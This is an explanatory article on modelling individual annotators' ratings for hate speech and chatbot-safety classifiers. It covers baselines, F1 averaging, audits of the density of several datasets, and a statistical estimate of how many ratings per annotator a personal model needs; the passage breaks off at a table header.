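# How many ratings a model of individual annotators needs: annotation density and new annotators in harm classification

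## What a per-annotator harm model predicts and what it has to beat

Online platforms and chatbot developers use harm classifiers to find hate speech, toxic comments and unsafe replies. These are text models that learn from examples people have judged. The people are called annotators, each text is an item, and one annotator's label on one item is a rating. Annotators often disagree, so developers usually collect several ratings per item and merge them into a single label, most often by majority vote. Perspectivist research, a branch of natural language processing, keeps the ratings separate and trains models to predict each annotator's rating. The field is no longer small. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) categorises more than 110 works on modelling disagreement.

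In an invented example, five annotators rate the comment "Anyone who votes for that party should be banned from having kids." Ana, Ben and Carla rate it harmful, and Dev and Emil rate it not harmful. A majority vote labels the comment harmful, just as it would if all five had agreed. The label doesn't record how many annotators disagreed or who they were. Perhaps Dev and Emil always rate political insults not harmful but rate slurs harmful. A per-annotator model relies on patterns like this, which the majority label doesn't preserve.

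Merging can also put contradictory labels in the training data. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different panels. If most of one panel finds the phrase offensive and most of the other doesn't, the classifier gets opposite labels for similar text, even if every annotator was consistent.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found disagreement on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a dataset with three ratings per post. Some of this could be careless reading. HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words behind their decision, which allows a partial check on posts where the panel split between "hate speech" and "offensive". Among pairs who chose different labels on these posts, 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words,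 so most were focusing on similar parts of the post. But three ratings per post can't separate a stable difference in threshold from a slip, as Muhumuza and colleagues concede. Annotators also contradict themselves, which no model will predict. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which annotators answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks.

### The rating matrix

A rating matrix has one row per item and one column per annotator. In the small example below, 1 means harmful, 0 means not harmful, and a dash means the annotator never rated the item. Comment 1 is the one about the voters.

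| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Emil | Ratings per item (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Comment 2 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | – | 3 |
| Comment 3 | 1 | – | – | 0 | – | 2 |
| Comment 4 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | 2 |
| **Ratings per annotator (*n*)** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | |

The number of ratings in a row, *k*, is how many people rated that item, and the number in a column, *n*, is how many items that person rated. A row can also represent a whole conversation, as in DICES, a set of chatbot exchanges that people rated for safety.

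Twelve of the 20 cells above are full. Real matrices are much emptier, and *k* and *n* can move in opposite directions. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for two well-known datasets. The Gab Hate Corpus has 27,665 posts and 18 annotators, with about 3.1 ratings per post and 4,807 per annotator, so roughly 17% of the matrix is full. MD-Agreement, a set of tweets rated for offensiveness, has five ratings per tweet, but they are spread over 819 annotators, and only 0.6% of the cells are full. The average annotator rated only about 66 tweets, which leaves very little data for learning about any one person.

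The per-annotator task is to predict a given annotator's rating of a given text, filling in an empty cell in the table of ratings. This is easily confused with predicting how a panel will split. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a shared task in which teams compete on common datasets, scores the two separately. A forecast that 60% of raters will call comment 1 harmful predicts the split perfectly but doesn't identify Dev as one of the other 40%.

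There are two families of model for this task. One, which Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues proposed, adds a separate output layer for each annotator, called a per-annotator head, to a shared text encoder. Each head is trained only on its own annotator's ratings, while the encoder is trained on all of them.

The alternative is to share one output layer across all annotators and learn a vector for each annotator, called an annotator embedding, which the model combines with its representation of the text. The vector is the only part of the model that differs between annotators. Xu and Jurgens regard models of this kind as the ones that scale to thousands of annotators with few ratings each.

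### Three things called "the majority"

Researchers usually ask whether a per-annotator model beats the majority. "Majority" can mean any of three baselines, and a model can beat one and lose to another.

**The vote of the other annotators on the same item** is one baseline. It predicts Dev's rating of comment 1 from the majority of the other four ratings. Dev's own rating must be left out. The full majority label matches three of the five raters, but partly because those three created it. When each person's own vote is removed, Dev and Emil each face a 3–1 vote for the wrong answer, and Ana, Ben and Carla each face a 2–2 tie. With coin flips for the ties, the expected score drops from 3 out of 5 to 1.5.

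*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same leave-one-out idea to measure how unusual an annotator is. Its disagreement score is the share of the other raters who gave a different rating, averaged over the annotator's items. On comment 1 it is 0.75 for Dev and 0.5 for Ana. Across 46 datasets and 15 algorithms, prediction error rose with this score. A researcher can therefore learn a good deal from other people's votes about which annotators will be hard to model. But predictions based on those votes can't replace a per-annotator model in practice, because a newly posted comment has no votes.

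**The majority-label model** is a text classifier trained on each item's most frequent rating. It can run on new text, and it predicts the same rating for every annotator. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025), in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation*, treat it mostly as a sanity check, but warn that specialised models do not always beat it. This is because existing datasets contain many items with broad agreement. When nine raters in ten agree on an item, the majority label is right for nine of them.

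A per-annotator model and the model it is compared with should be scored against the same labels. On the Gab Hate Corpus, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues report an F1 of 57.3 for the majority-label model and 63.2 for per-annotator heads. (F1, defined exactly below, is an accuracy score that balances missed cases against false alarms.) They note that these scores are not directly comparable, because the 57.3 measures agreement with majority labels and the 63.2 measures agreement with individual ratings. When the heads' predictions are combined by vote and scored against the majority label, the F1 is 59.5, a lead of about two points at predicting the majority label rather than individual ratings.

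Muhumuza and colleagues trained 106 heads on HateXplain, averaged their outputs, and scored the average against the majority label. On disputed posts, the average was 54.5% accurate, compared with 57.9% for the majority-label model. This is fair evidence against using averaged heads to recover a majority label. It doesn't show whether Dev's head predicts Dev's ratings, because averaging can hide a minority view that individual heads had learned, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

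**The text-only model** trains on every individual rating, without annotator identities. Comment 1 supplies five training examples, three labeled harmful and two labeled not harmful, so the model's best possible prediction is a 0.6 probability of a harmful rating.

This is the stricter test of whether knowing the annotator helps. Suppose another comment uses almost the same words as comment 1, and five different annotators all rate it not harmful. Majority voting gives the classifier one "harmful" label and one "not harmful" label for nearly identical text, so it could predict either. The ten individual ratings are three "harmful" and seven "not harmful", so a text-only model trained on them predicts "not harmful" and is right for seven of the ten. A majority-label model that predicted "harmful" would be right for three. The text-only model therefore gets four more of the ten ratings right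 without any information about the annotators.

A per-annotator model trains on unmerged ratings and receives the annotator's identity, while a majority-label model does neither. If the per-annotator model performs better, either difference might be the reason. Comparing it with a text-only model that uses the same encoder and the same unmerged ratings isolates the effect of identity.

Sarumi and colleagues compared a text-only model with versions that added several kinds of annotator information. Adding a learned token for each annotator (a form of annotator embedding) raised F1 on individual ratings from 68.5 to 76.5 on the Gab Hate Corpus and from 68.6 to 77.6 on HS-Brexit, a set of tweets about Brexit rated for hate speech. When they turned the predictions into majority votes and scored those against the majority labels, the text-only model did slightly better on HS-Brexit, 72.7 to 72.2.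 The models and tweets were the same in both comparisons, so the nine-point advantage disappeared only because the target changed from individual ratings to majority labels.

Adding annotator IDs to a model doesn't always improve its predictions. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predicted offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 4, using a dataset with about 20 ratings per annotator. Their text-only model was off by 0.88 points on average, and adding annotator IDs raised the error slightly, to 0.92. The cause may be the model rather than the number of ratings. Fleisig and colleagues report that an earlier system by Gordon and colleagues had an error of 0.61 on the same dataset when given IDs and demographic details, while their own model had an error of 0.80 with those inputs. They suspect that their model, which takes the ID as a piece of text, makes poor use of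 it.

A reader also can't tell from the label "text only" what a baseline was trained on, so this needs checking. Fleisig and colleagues describe their baseline as trained on the average rating of each item, which makes it similar to the majority-label model. The "text-based baseline" in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also learns the mean rating but is tested on individual ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) uses the term "content-only baseline" and cites earlier work in which annotator embeddings failed to beat one.

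### Pooled and annotator-level F1

Even with the right baseline, the result can depend on how the scores are averaged across people. For a single class, say "harmful", F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* counts the ratings the model correctly predicts as harmful, *FP* its false alarms and *FN* the harmful ratings it misses. Macro F1 is the plain average of this figure over the classes, here "harmful" and "not harmful".

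Pooled F1 computes macro F1 once over all annotator-item pairs in the test set, so someone with 500 test ratings counts a hundred times as much as someone with five. Annotator-level F1 computes macro F1 for each person and then averages over people, so each person counts equally. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) reports both, under the names global-level and annotator-level F1.

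In a simple example, one prolific annotator has 20 test ratings and two sparse annotators have four each. Each person rated half of their items "harmful", and each model makes equally many errors on the two classes, so macro F1 equals accuracy.

| | Test ratings | Model X correct | Model X F1 | Model Y correct | Model Y F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific annotator | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 14 | 0.70 |
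| Sparse annotator 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Sparse annotator 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| **Pooled F1** | 28 | 22 | **0.79** | 20 | **0.71** |
| **Annotator-level F1** | | | **0.63** | | **0.73** |

Model X wins on pooled F1 and Model Y on annotator-level F1. For the two sparse annotators, X is no better than a coin.

Pooled and annotator-level F1 can rank real models differently. On MD-Agreement, Mokhberian and colleagues compared per-annotator heads with a majority-label model. The heads scored higher on pooled F1 (74.2 versus 72.0) but lower on annotator-level F1 (61.9 versus 66.8), which they attribute to undertrained heads for annotators with few ratings. The order flipped in the same way on their other two datasets, one on irony and one on toxicity, though the annotator-level gaps there were small relative to the variation between runs. The embedding model they propose beat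 both on MD-Agreement, with 77.4 pooled and 69.7 annotator-level. Because the majority-label model was trained on merged ratings, its comparison with the embedding model doesn't separate the benefit of knowing who the annotator is from the benefit of training on unmerged ratings.

Annotator-level F1 is the natural choice if the aim is to represent each person, and *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (2023) uses it for that reason. It is also unstable. If Model Y had missed two of sparse annotator 1's four ratings, one in each class, its annotator-level score would have fallen from 0.73 to 0.57, below Model X. Annotators who give nearly all items the same label are a bigger problem. Suppose someone rated all four test items "not harmful" and the model got three right. F1 is 0.86 for "not harmful" and 0 for "harmful", so macro F1 is 0.43 even though accuracy is 75%.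 With only a few test ratings per person, a lead of a point or two on this measure is weak evidence that one model is better.

### New annotators

As researchers usually compute them, neither score covers annotators who have no ratings in the training data. Ignatev and colleagues follow Mokhberian and colleagues in moving an annotator's ratings into the training data if that annotator appears in the test data but not in the training data. Sarumi and colleagues keep the same annotators in every split. Lowmanstone and colleagues ensure that each annotator has at least one rating in the training data.

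New annotators keep arriving in deployment. A cold-start annotator is one for whom the model has no ratings, or only a handful. Without any ratings, the model has no trained head or learned vector for that person. Ignatev and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, which receives only an ID for each annotator.

Anyone planning to build such a model therefore has to work out how many ratings it needs, per annotator and per item, before it predicts individuals better than a model that ignores who they are. They also have to decide what it should predict for a new annotator who has rated few or no items.

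## Counting the ratings in a harm dataset

Most people who want to model individual annotators start from a dataset someone else collected, and its rating matrix limits what they can find out. If each person rated 20 comments, no analysis can show how well a model would do with 200 ratings per person. So it is worth counting the ratings before choosing a model.

### The audit

The counts below can be computed from just a list of who rated which comment and what rating they gave. The last column shows the counts for the four comments and five annotators in the small matrix above.

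| Quantity | How to get it | Small matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Items, *I* | Number of rows | 4 |
| Annotators, *A* | Number of columns | 5 |
| Total ratings, *R* | Number of filled cells | 12 |
| Mean *n* | *R* / *A* | 2.4 |
| Median *n* | The middle annotator, sorted by *n* | 2 |
| Spread of *n* | Standard deviation across annotators | 1.0 |
| Mean *k* | *R* / *I* | 3 |
| Share of filled cells | *R* / (*I* × *A*) | 60% |
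| Co-rated items per pair of annotators | Formula below | 1.5 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Formula below | −0.10 |

There are two ways to reach the total, and they have to give the same answer:

$$R = A\,\bar{n} = I\,\bar{k}$$

In the example, 5 × 2.4 and 4 × 3 both equal 12. Checking that the two products match catches real mistakes. A table of five datasets in *Beyond Demographics* lists 50 "labels per instance" for the offensiveness data, but it also lists 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments, which makes *k* about 8.7. The 50 is the number of ratings per annotator, since 13,036 ratings divided by 262 annotators is 49.8. The running text puts the number of annotators at 1,500, which would make *n* about 9. Someone who planned a study around the wrong figure would be off by a factor of nearly six.

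The number of co-rated items is how many items two annotators have both rated, averaged over all pairs of annotators:

$$\bar{c} = \frac{\sum_i k_i(k_i - 1)}{A(A-1)}$$

Here *k*ᵢ is the number of ratings on item *i*. The small matrix gives (20 + 6 + 2 + 2) / 20 = 1.5. Ana and Dev rated three of the same comments and disagreed on two, which hints that Ana is stricter. Ben and Emil have only comment 1 in common. If two people share no items and one rates far more items harmful, that person may simply have seen worse comments.

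### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha compares the annotators' rate of disagreement with the rate expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. It suits matrices like these because it works with empty cells and any number of raters per item.

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, is the average share of rater pairs who disagree on a comment, with each comment weighted by its number of ratings. Six of the ten pairs disagree on comment 1, two of three on comment 2, the only pair on comment 3, and none on comment 4, so *D*ₒ = (5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.667 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 12 = 0.583. The expected disagreement, *D*ₑ, is the chance that two ratings drawn at random from the whole table differ. With five harmful and seven not harmful ratings, *D*ₑ = (2 × 5 × 7) / (12 × 11) = 0.530. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.583 / 0.530 = −0.10.

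Full agreement gives an alpha of 1, and ratings that agree no more than shuffled ones give 0. A negative value means that the ratings agree less than shuffled ones would, though four comments are far too few to draw any conclusion from −0.10. On scales with more than two steps, analysts usually use a version of alpha that counts a gap of three steps as a larger disagreement than a gap of one.

It is easy to read too much into a low alpha when harmful items are rare. Suppose two annotators rate 100 posts. Both flag the same two, and each flags three more that the other passes. They agree on 94 of the 100 posts, but alpha is only 0.37 because two people who rarely flag anything would agree on most posts by chance.

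Alpha also can't distinguish stable differences between annotators from carelessness. Suppose Fay flags six of ten comments and Gus flags only three of those six. Alpha is 0.42 whether Gus flags exactly the three that contain a slur or picks three of the six at random. A per-annotator model could learn Gus's rule in the first case but nothing useful in the second. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, argue that agreement is the wrong thing to demand. They expect a strict and a lenient rater to label the same comment differently, but want each rater to be consistent. Checking consistency directly requires the same person to rate the same item twice, so an audit should also record whether the dataset has any repeat ratings.

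Annotation instructions also affect why annotators disagree. Sarumi and colleagues class the Gab Hate Corpus and HS-Brexit as prescriptive, meaning that the guidelines discouraged annotators from using their own judgement. Disagreement under such guidelines is more likely to include people misapplying a definition. MD-Agreement and ConvAbuse, a set of about 4,000 dialogues between users and two conversational agents, fall between prescriptive datasets and those that encouraged annotators to use their own judgement.

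### Few annotators or few ratings

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected toxicity ratings from far more people than rated any of these four datasets. In the table below, the basic counts and alphas for the other datasets come from Sarumi and colleagues, and the shares of filled cells and the co-rated items are calculated from those figures.

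| Dataset | Annotators | Items | Mean *n* (standard deviation) | Mean *k* | Cells filled | Co-rated items per pair | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | 6 | 1,120 | 1,120 (0) | 6 | 100% | 1,120 | 0.35 |
| ConvAbuse | 8 | 4,050 | 1,521 (207) | 3.0 | 38% | about 490 | 0.65 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 18 | 27,665 | 4,807 (3,185) | 3.1 | 17% | about 615 | 0.25 |
| MD-Agreement | 819 | 10,753 | 66 (144) | 5 | 0.6% | 0.3 | 0.36 |
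| Kumar and colleagues | 17,280 | 107,620 | 20 to 31 | 3.2 to 5 | under 0.03% | under 0.01 | – |

The mean number of ratings per annotator in MD-Agreement is a poor guide to how many tweets a typical annotator rated. The standard deviation is more than twice the mean, and because nobody can rate fewer than one tweet, this implies that a few very active people are pulling the mean up. In one hypothetical split, 82 of the 819 annotators rate about 497 tweets each and the other 737 rate about 18 each. This gives a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 144, as in the real data, but the median is 18, and a tenth of the annotators supply three quarters of the ratings. If 41 people instead rated about 692 tweets each and the rest about 33, the mean and standard deviation would be the same, but the median would be 33. Finding the actual median therefore requires the ratings file.

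They do determine something else. Pick a rating at random, instead of an annotator, and ask how many tweets the person behind it rated. The average answer is

$$\bar{n} + \frac{s^2}{\bar{n}} = 66 + \frac{144^2}{66} \approx 380$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of *n*. Pooled F1 weights people in just this way, so on MD-Agreement it mostly scores predictions for annotators with hundreds of ratings. That fits the result above in which per-annotator heads beat the majority-label model on pooled F1 there and lost to it on annotator-level F1.

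Filtering can greatly change the mean number of ratings per annotator. Sarumi and colleagues also use a dataset of Reddit verdicts on who is at fault in a personal conflict. It has 327,000 verdicts from 86,000 authors, a mean of just under four each. They kept only the 2,500 most active authors, which raised the mean to 46.5. Results on the filtered data are therefore about people who post many verdicts.

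The three datasets at the top of the table are narrow: a handful of people, each with hundreds or thousands of ratings. There is no shortage of data on any one of them. The shortage is of people. HS-Brexit has three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three people with a Western background, so a difference between the two groups could easily be a difference between six individuals. The eight ConvAbuse annotators are experts in gender studies, which may help to explain their high alpha, and they are an odd sample from which to predict the general public. (The description of ConvAbuse also has a small puzzle in it. If at least three experts rated every dialogue, a mean of 3.00 would leave no room for a standard deviation of 0.88, so some dialogues must have fewer than three.)

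MD-Agreement has many annotators but few ratings from most of them. On average, a pair of annotators has rated a third of a tweet in common, so at least two thirds of pairs have no tweets in common. Recruiting another 800 people to rate 18 tweets each would do little to help a model predict the ratings of the existing annotators. The Gab Hate Corpus has 18 annotators, and collecting another 10,000 ratings from them would not help a model predict the ratings of someone new.

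Kumar and colleagues' dataset is the extreme case of many people with few ratings each. They recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked each to rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale. They collected ratings until every comment had five. The totals don't match, since 17,280 participants rating 20 comments each would produce 345,600 ratings, while five ratings on each of 107,620 comments make 538,100. If some people took the survey more than once, the totals would match at an average of 31 ratings per participant, but this is a guess. The difference between 20 and 31 ratings per participant hardly matters for planning, because both numbers are small.

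Kumar and colleagues chose five ratings per comment based on a pilot in which 100 people rated 200 comments, with ten people rating each comment. They counted how many ratings it took for a comment's running average to come within 10% of its final average. Two ratings were enough for 37% of comments and five for 78%. This probably overstates how well five ratings work, since the first five are half of the ten that make up the final average. More importantly, the pilot tested only how many ratings it takes to estimate a comment's average, so it doesn't show how many ratings it takes to model a person. The length of the survey determined *n*, the number of ratings per person, and the median participant took 13 minutes.

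They also chose comments that people were likely to argue about. Half of the dataset came from comments with toxicity scores between 0.5 and 0.8 on Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. That range includes the scores where pilot raters agreed least. Raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments in the dataset. This is useful for studying individual differences, but a per-annotator model would help less on ordinary posts, most of which nobody would dispute.

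### DICES

DICES is a pair of datasets with unusually many ratings per item. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) started from about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

DICES-990 has 990 conversations and 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, each of whom rated only part of the set. Aroyo and colleagues report 60 to 70 ratings per conversation and flagged 13 raters for low-quality work. Their total of 72,103 ratings includes those 13 raters and averages about 417 per rater, so 42% of the possible rater-conversation pairs have a rating.

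The researchers designed DICES-350 so that every rater would judge every conversation. They sampled 350 conversations, half previously labeled "safe" and half "unsafe". They aimed for 120 US raters, spread equally over 12 groups formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups, and ended up with 123.

After checking whether the conversation was legible, each rater answered 16 safety questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Eight questions were about harmful content, four about unfair bias, two about policy violations such as promoting brands, and one each about misinformation and political affiliation. The overall rating is "unsafe" if any answer is "yes", and "unsure" if there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure". Otherwise it is "safe". About 60% of the overall ratings are safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Two raters can therefore both rate a conversation unsafe for different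 reasons, and a model given only the overall rating has no information about those reasons.

Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 of the 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were 57 women and 47 men. By age, 49 were Gen Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were Gen X or older. By ethnicity, 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. The ethnic groups are similar in size except for the smaller multiracial group, but nearly half of the raters are Gen Z. Going by the counts before and after, the filter removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters.

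Removing an annotator who gives the same answer every time makes sense if they weren't reading, but less so if they honestly consider all 350 replies acceptable, because a per-annotator model is supposed to capture severity, even in extreme cases like this. Timing only partly distinguishes these cases, and Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

All 104 remaining raters judged all 350 conversations, so the filtered dataset should have 104 × 350 = 36,400 ratings, the figure Aroyo and colleagues give. *Beyond Demographics* gives 36,050 ratings from 104 annotators. The difference is 350, one person's complete set. Leaving out one annotator's ratings but still counting that annotator would explain it. *GRASP* (2023), a study of disagreement between groups of raters, lists 104 raters per conversation and 582,400 answers, which is 36,400 × 16 and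 so supports the higher number.

The copy of DICES-350 that comes with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, is unfiltered and has 43,050 rows from 123 raters. *Beyond Demographics* describes the filtered set in its text, but the training and test splits it lists also add up to 123 annotators and 43,050 ratings. If its experiments ran on those splits, they included the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped. Anyone comparing results on DICES-350 should check which version each study used, and should count a person's overall verdict on a conversation as one rating, however many questions it is based on.

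Even 104 ratings per conversation don't establish which conversations are unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority vote with labels from trust-and-safety experts. The two differed on 34% of conversations, and in most of these the expert had chosen "unsafe" and the crowd "safe". More ratings per item only give a better estimate of what this crowd thinks.

### Measuring Hate Speech

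A small share of the comments in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus have many ratings each, and the rest have few. Kennedy and colleagues collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and recruited 11,143 US workers on Mechanical Turk to rate them. They oversampled comments that were likely to be hateful or supportive towards some identity group, to cover the whole range.

Each rating is a questionnaire with ten questions. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which reuses the corpus to compare language models with human raters, lists them. They cover sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, status, attacking or defending a group, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and whether the comment is hate speech. The hate speech question has three possible answers and the others have five.

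Every annotator received 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary, each meant to get four ratings. The other six, one from each of six severity levels, came from a reference set used for all annotators. Sachdeva and Boudol report that the reference set had 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each.

If all 11,143 annotators finished their 26 comments, the total is 289,718 ratings. Of these, 66,858 (23%) fall on the 70 reference comments, or about 955 each before any quality filtering. The remaining 222,860 are spread over some 50,000 comments, at four or five each. The overall mean is 5.8 ratings per comment, which is typical of neither group. As with *n* in MD-Agreement, the mean combines two very different groups, but here they are groups of rows in the matrix.

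Each annotator rated only 26 of the 50,070 comments, or 0.05%. Releases of the corpus differ in size, and Kennedy and colleagues removed raters whose answers looked unreliable, so *n* and *k* need recounting on whichever copy one downloads. Each annotator answered ten questions per comment, giving 260 answers per person, but these answers overlap heavily. The correlations between questions run from 0.31 to 0.93, and someone who finds a comment violent will usually find it disrespectful too. For learning which kinds of comment a person objects to, the effective number of observations is therefore much closer to 26 than to 260.

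The reference comments help make annotators comparable. If one person flags 15 of their 20 ordinary comments and another flags 5 of a different 20, the first may be stricter or may have seen worse comments. Ratings of reference comments they share help distinguish these explanations. Two annotators chosen at random share about half a reference comment on average (6 × 6 / 70), compared with around 0.005 ordinary comments. Six reference comments per person therefore raise the overlap about a hundredfold, and people with no comment in common are still linked through others who rated the same reference comments. Kennedy and colleagues use these links to estimate each annotator's severity with a Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing.

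This design is good for placing 11,000 people on a scale from lenient to strict, but weak for learning that a particular person minds religious insults more than political ones, because that person may have seen only two or three of each.

Annotators' pay and willingness to keep working explain much of the difference between these datasets. The median annotator took 49 minutes to complete the 26 questionnaires and earned $7. Raters in DICES-350 spent a median of 120 seconds on a conversation, so 350 conversations would take nearly 12 hours at that pace. Crowd workers will readily do one sitting, which yields 20 or 30 ratings, but getting hundreds from the same person means hiring them for days.

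### Thinning the data to test smaller numbers

To learn how accuracy depends on the number of ratings, researchers train a model on all the ratings in a dataset, then on half of them, then on a tenth, and plot the results. They can't test more ratings than the dataset contains, so the audit gives the upper limits. The table is based on the assumption that a fifth of each person's ratings go into the test set.

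| Dataset | Ratings per annotator left for training | Most ratings per item | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | 896 | 6 | 6 |
| ConvAbuse | about 1,220 on average | about 3 | 8 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | about 3,850 on average | about 3 | 18 |
| DICES-350 (filtered) | 280 | 104 | 104 |
| DICES-990 (unfiltered) | about 330 on average | about 73 | 173 |
| MD-Agreement | 53 on average, fewer for most | 5 | 819 |
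| Measuring Hate Speech | 21 | about 4, or 955 on 70 comments | 11,143 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 16, or about 25 if people took part twice | 5 | 17,280 |

With the Gab Hate Corpus, a researcher can plot model performance from 10 ratings per annotator up to several thousand and see where the curve flattens. But the corpus has only 18 annotators, so the curve may depend on who they happen to be. A researcher also can't use it to test whether 10 ratings per post would beat 3. The data of Kumar and colleagues has an excellent sample of people but few ratings from each. If the break-even point is 50 ratings per annotator, a study on this data will find only that the per-annotator model loses, which wouldn't show that such models don't work.

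The number of annotators in a dataset matters most for predicting the ratings of new annotators. When a model has no information about someone, its best prediction depends on how much people differ in severity, which has to be estimated from the annotators in the dataset. If severity is roughly normally distributed, the relative error of the standard deviation estimated from $A$ annotators is about $1/\sqrt{2(A-1)}$. That is 32% with the six annotators of HS-Brexit, 17% with the 18 of the Gab Hate Corpus and 7% with the 104 of DICES-350. These are lower limits because they assume that each annotator's severity is known exactly.

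The two DICES datasets are the only ones in which a researcher can vary both *n* and *k* over a wide range, and Aroyo and colleagues themselves suggest resampling them to imitate studies with fewer raters. DICES-350 is the simpler of the two to thin because every rater judged every conversation. Thinning it still takes some care, because the total number of ratings, the number of items, *n* and *k* depend on one another. Suppose a researcher wants to test 50 ratings per annotator instead of 280. If everyone keeps the same 50 conversations, *k* stays at 104, but the model learns from only 50 texts, and any loss of accuracy may come from that. If each person keeps a different random 50, the model still learns from all 280 texts, but *k* falls to about 19.

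Thinning only some of the annotators is a cleaner test. Cutting ten people to 50 ratings each and leaving the other 94 alone keeps every text in the training data and lowers *k* only to about 96, so a drop in accuracy for those ten is mostly due to having fewer of their ratings. Repeating this with different sets of ten shows how much the result depends on which people are chosen.

The weakness of DICES-350 is that it has only 350 conversations, all from attempts to provoke one chatbot. The 280 used for training are very few for a text model. Someone's 280 ratings may help a model predict how they judge provoked chatbot replies, but help much less in predicting how they would judge a tweet.

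## Estimating the break-even number of ratings

Before training anything, a developer can estimate how many ratings per annotator a personal model needs. The calculation uses how much annotators differ from one another and how noisy each person's ratings are. The developer can estimate both from an existing dataset.

### One offset per annotator

Suppose that annotator *j*'s rating of item *i* has three parts:

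$$r_{ij} = m_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $m_i$ is the item mean, the average rating that all annotators would give the item. The offset $b_j$ is the annotator's severity as a single number, positive for someone who rates everything as more harmful than others do. The rest, $e_{ij}$, is noise, which includes slips of attention and any reaction specific to this combination of annotator and item. Offsets and noise both average zero, with variances τ² and σ² respectively. We assume for now that a text model predicts $m_i$ perfectly.

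A model that doesn't use the annotator's identity predicts $m_i$ for everyone. Its error on Dev's rating is his offset plus the noise, so its expected squared error is τ² + σ².

A personal model first estimates Dev's offset by subtracting the item mean from each of his *n* ratings and averaging the differences. Averaging doesn't remove all the noise, so the estimate has an error of variance σ²/*n*. Dev's next rating contains new noise of variance σ², so the expected squared error of the personal prediction is σ² + σ²/*n*.

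Both errors contain σ², because no model can predict noise. The personal offset therefore wins when σ²/*n* is smaller than τ², which means

$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

With τ² = 0.2 and σ² = 0.8, the two models break even at four ratings, and the personal model has the lower error from the fifth. With a single rating, its error is 1.6, compared with 1.0 for the other model, because one rating is mostly noise. If annotators differ less, say τ² = 0.05 and σ² = 0.95, the break-even point rises to 19 ratings.

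A real text model doesn't predict the item mean perfectly. If its errors have variance ν² and are unrelated from item to item, they add to the noise in Dev's differences, and the threshold rises to (σ² + ν²)/τ². A developer with a weak text model therefore needs more ratings from each person. In the first example, ν² = 0.4 raises the threshold from 4 to 6.

We can estimate τ² by computing each annotator's average difference from the item means, taking the variance of those averages, and subtracting σ²/*n*. The subtraction is needed because the averages contain noise, which makes their variance τ² + σ²/*n*. For example, if annotators with 20 ratings each have averages with variance 0.24, and each annotator's differences vary around their own average with variance 0.8, then τ² is about 0.24 − 0.8/20 = 0.20.

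### Partial pooling

Nobody has to choose between the group mean and the raw personal offset. Partial pooling multiplies the raw offset by a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which pulls it towards the group average of zero. The expected squared error is then

$$\sigma^2 + (1-w)^2\tau^2 + w^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The middle term is the cost of ignoring part of a real difference, and the last term is the cost of trusting noise. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight and the error that goes with it:

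$$w^* = \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{error} = \sigma^2 + \frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

This is an old result in exam marking. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) gives the same weighted average for a student's ability, combining the student's own scores with the mean of all students.

The table shows the errors for τ² = 0.2 and σ² = 0.8. No method can get below 0.8.

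| Ratings from the annotator (*n*) | Group mean only (pooled) | Raw personal offset | Partial pooling | Weight on own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
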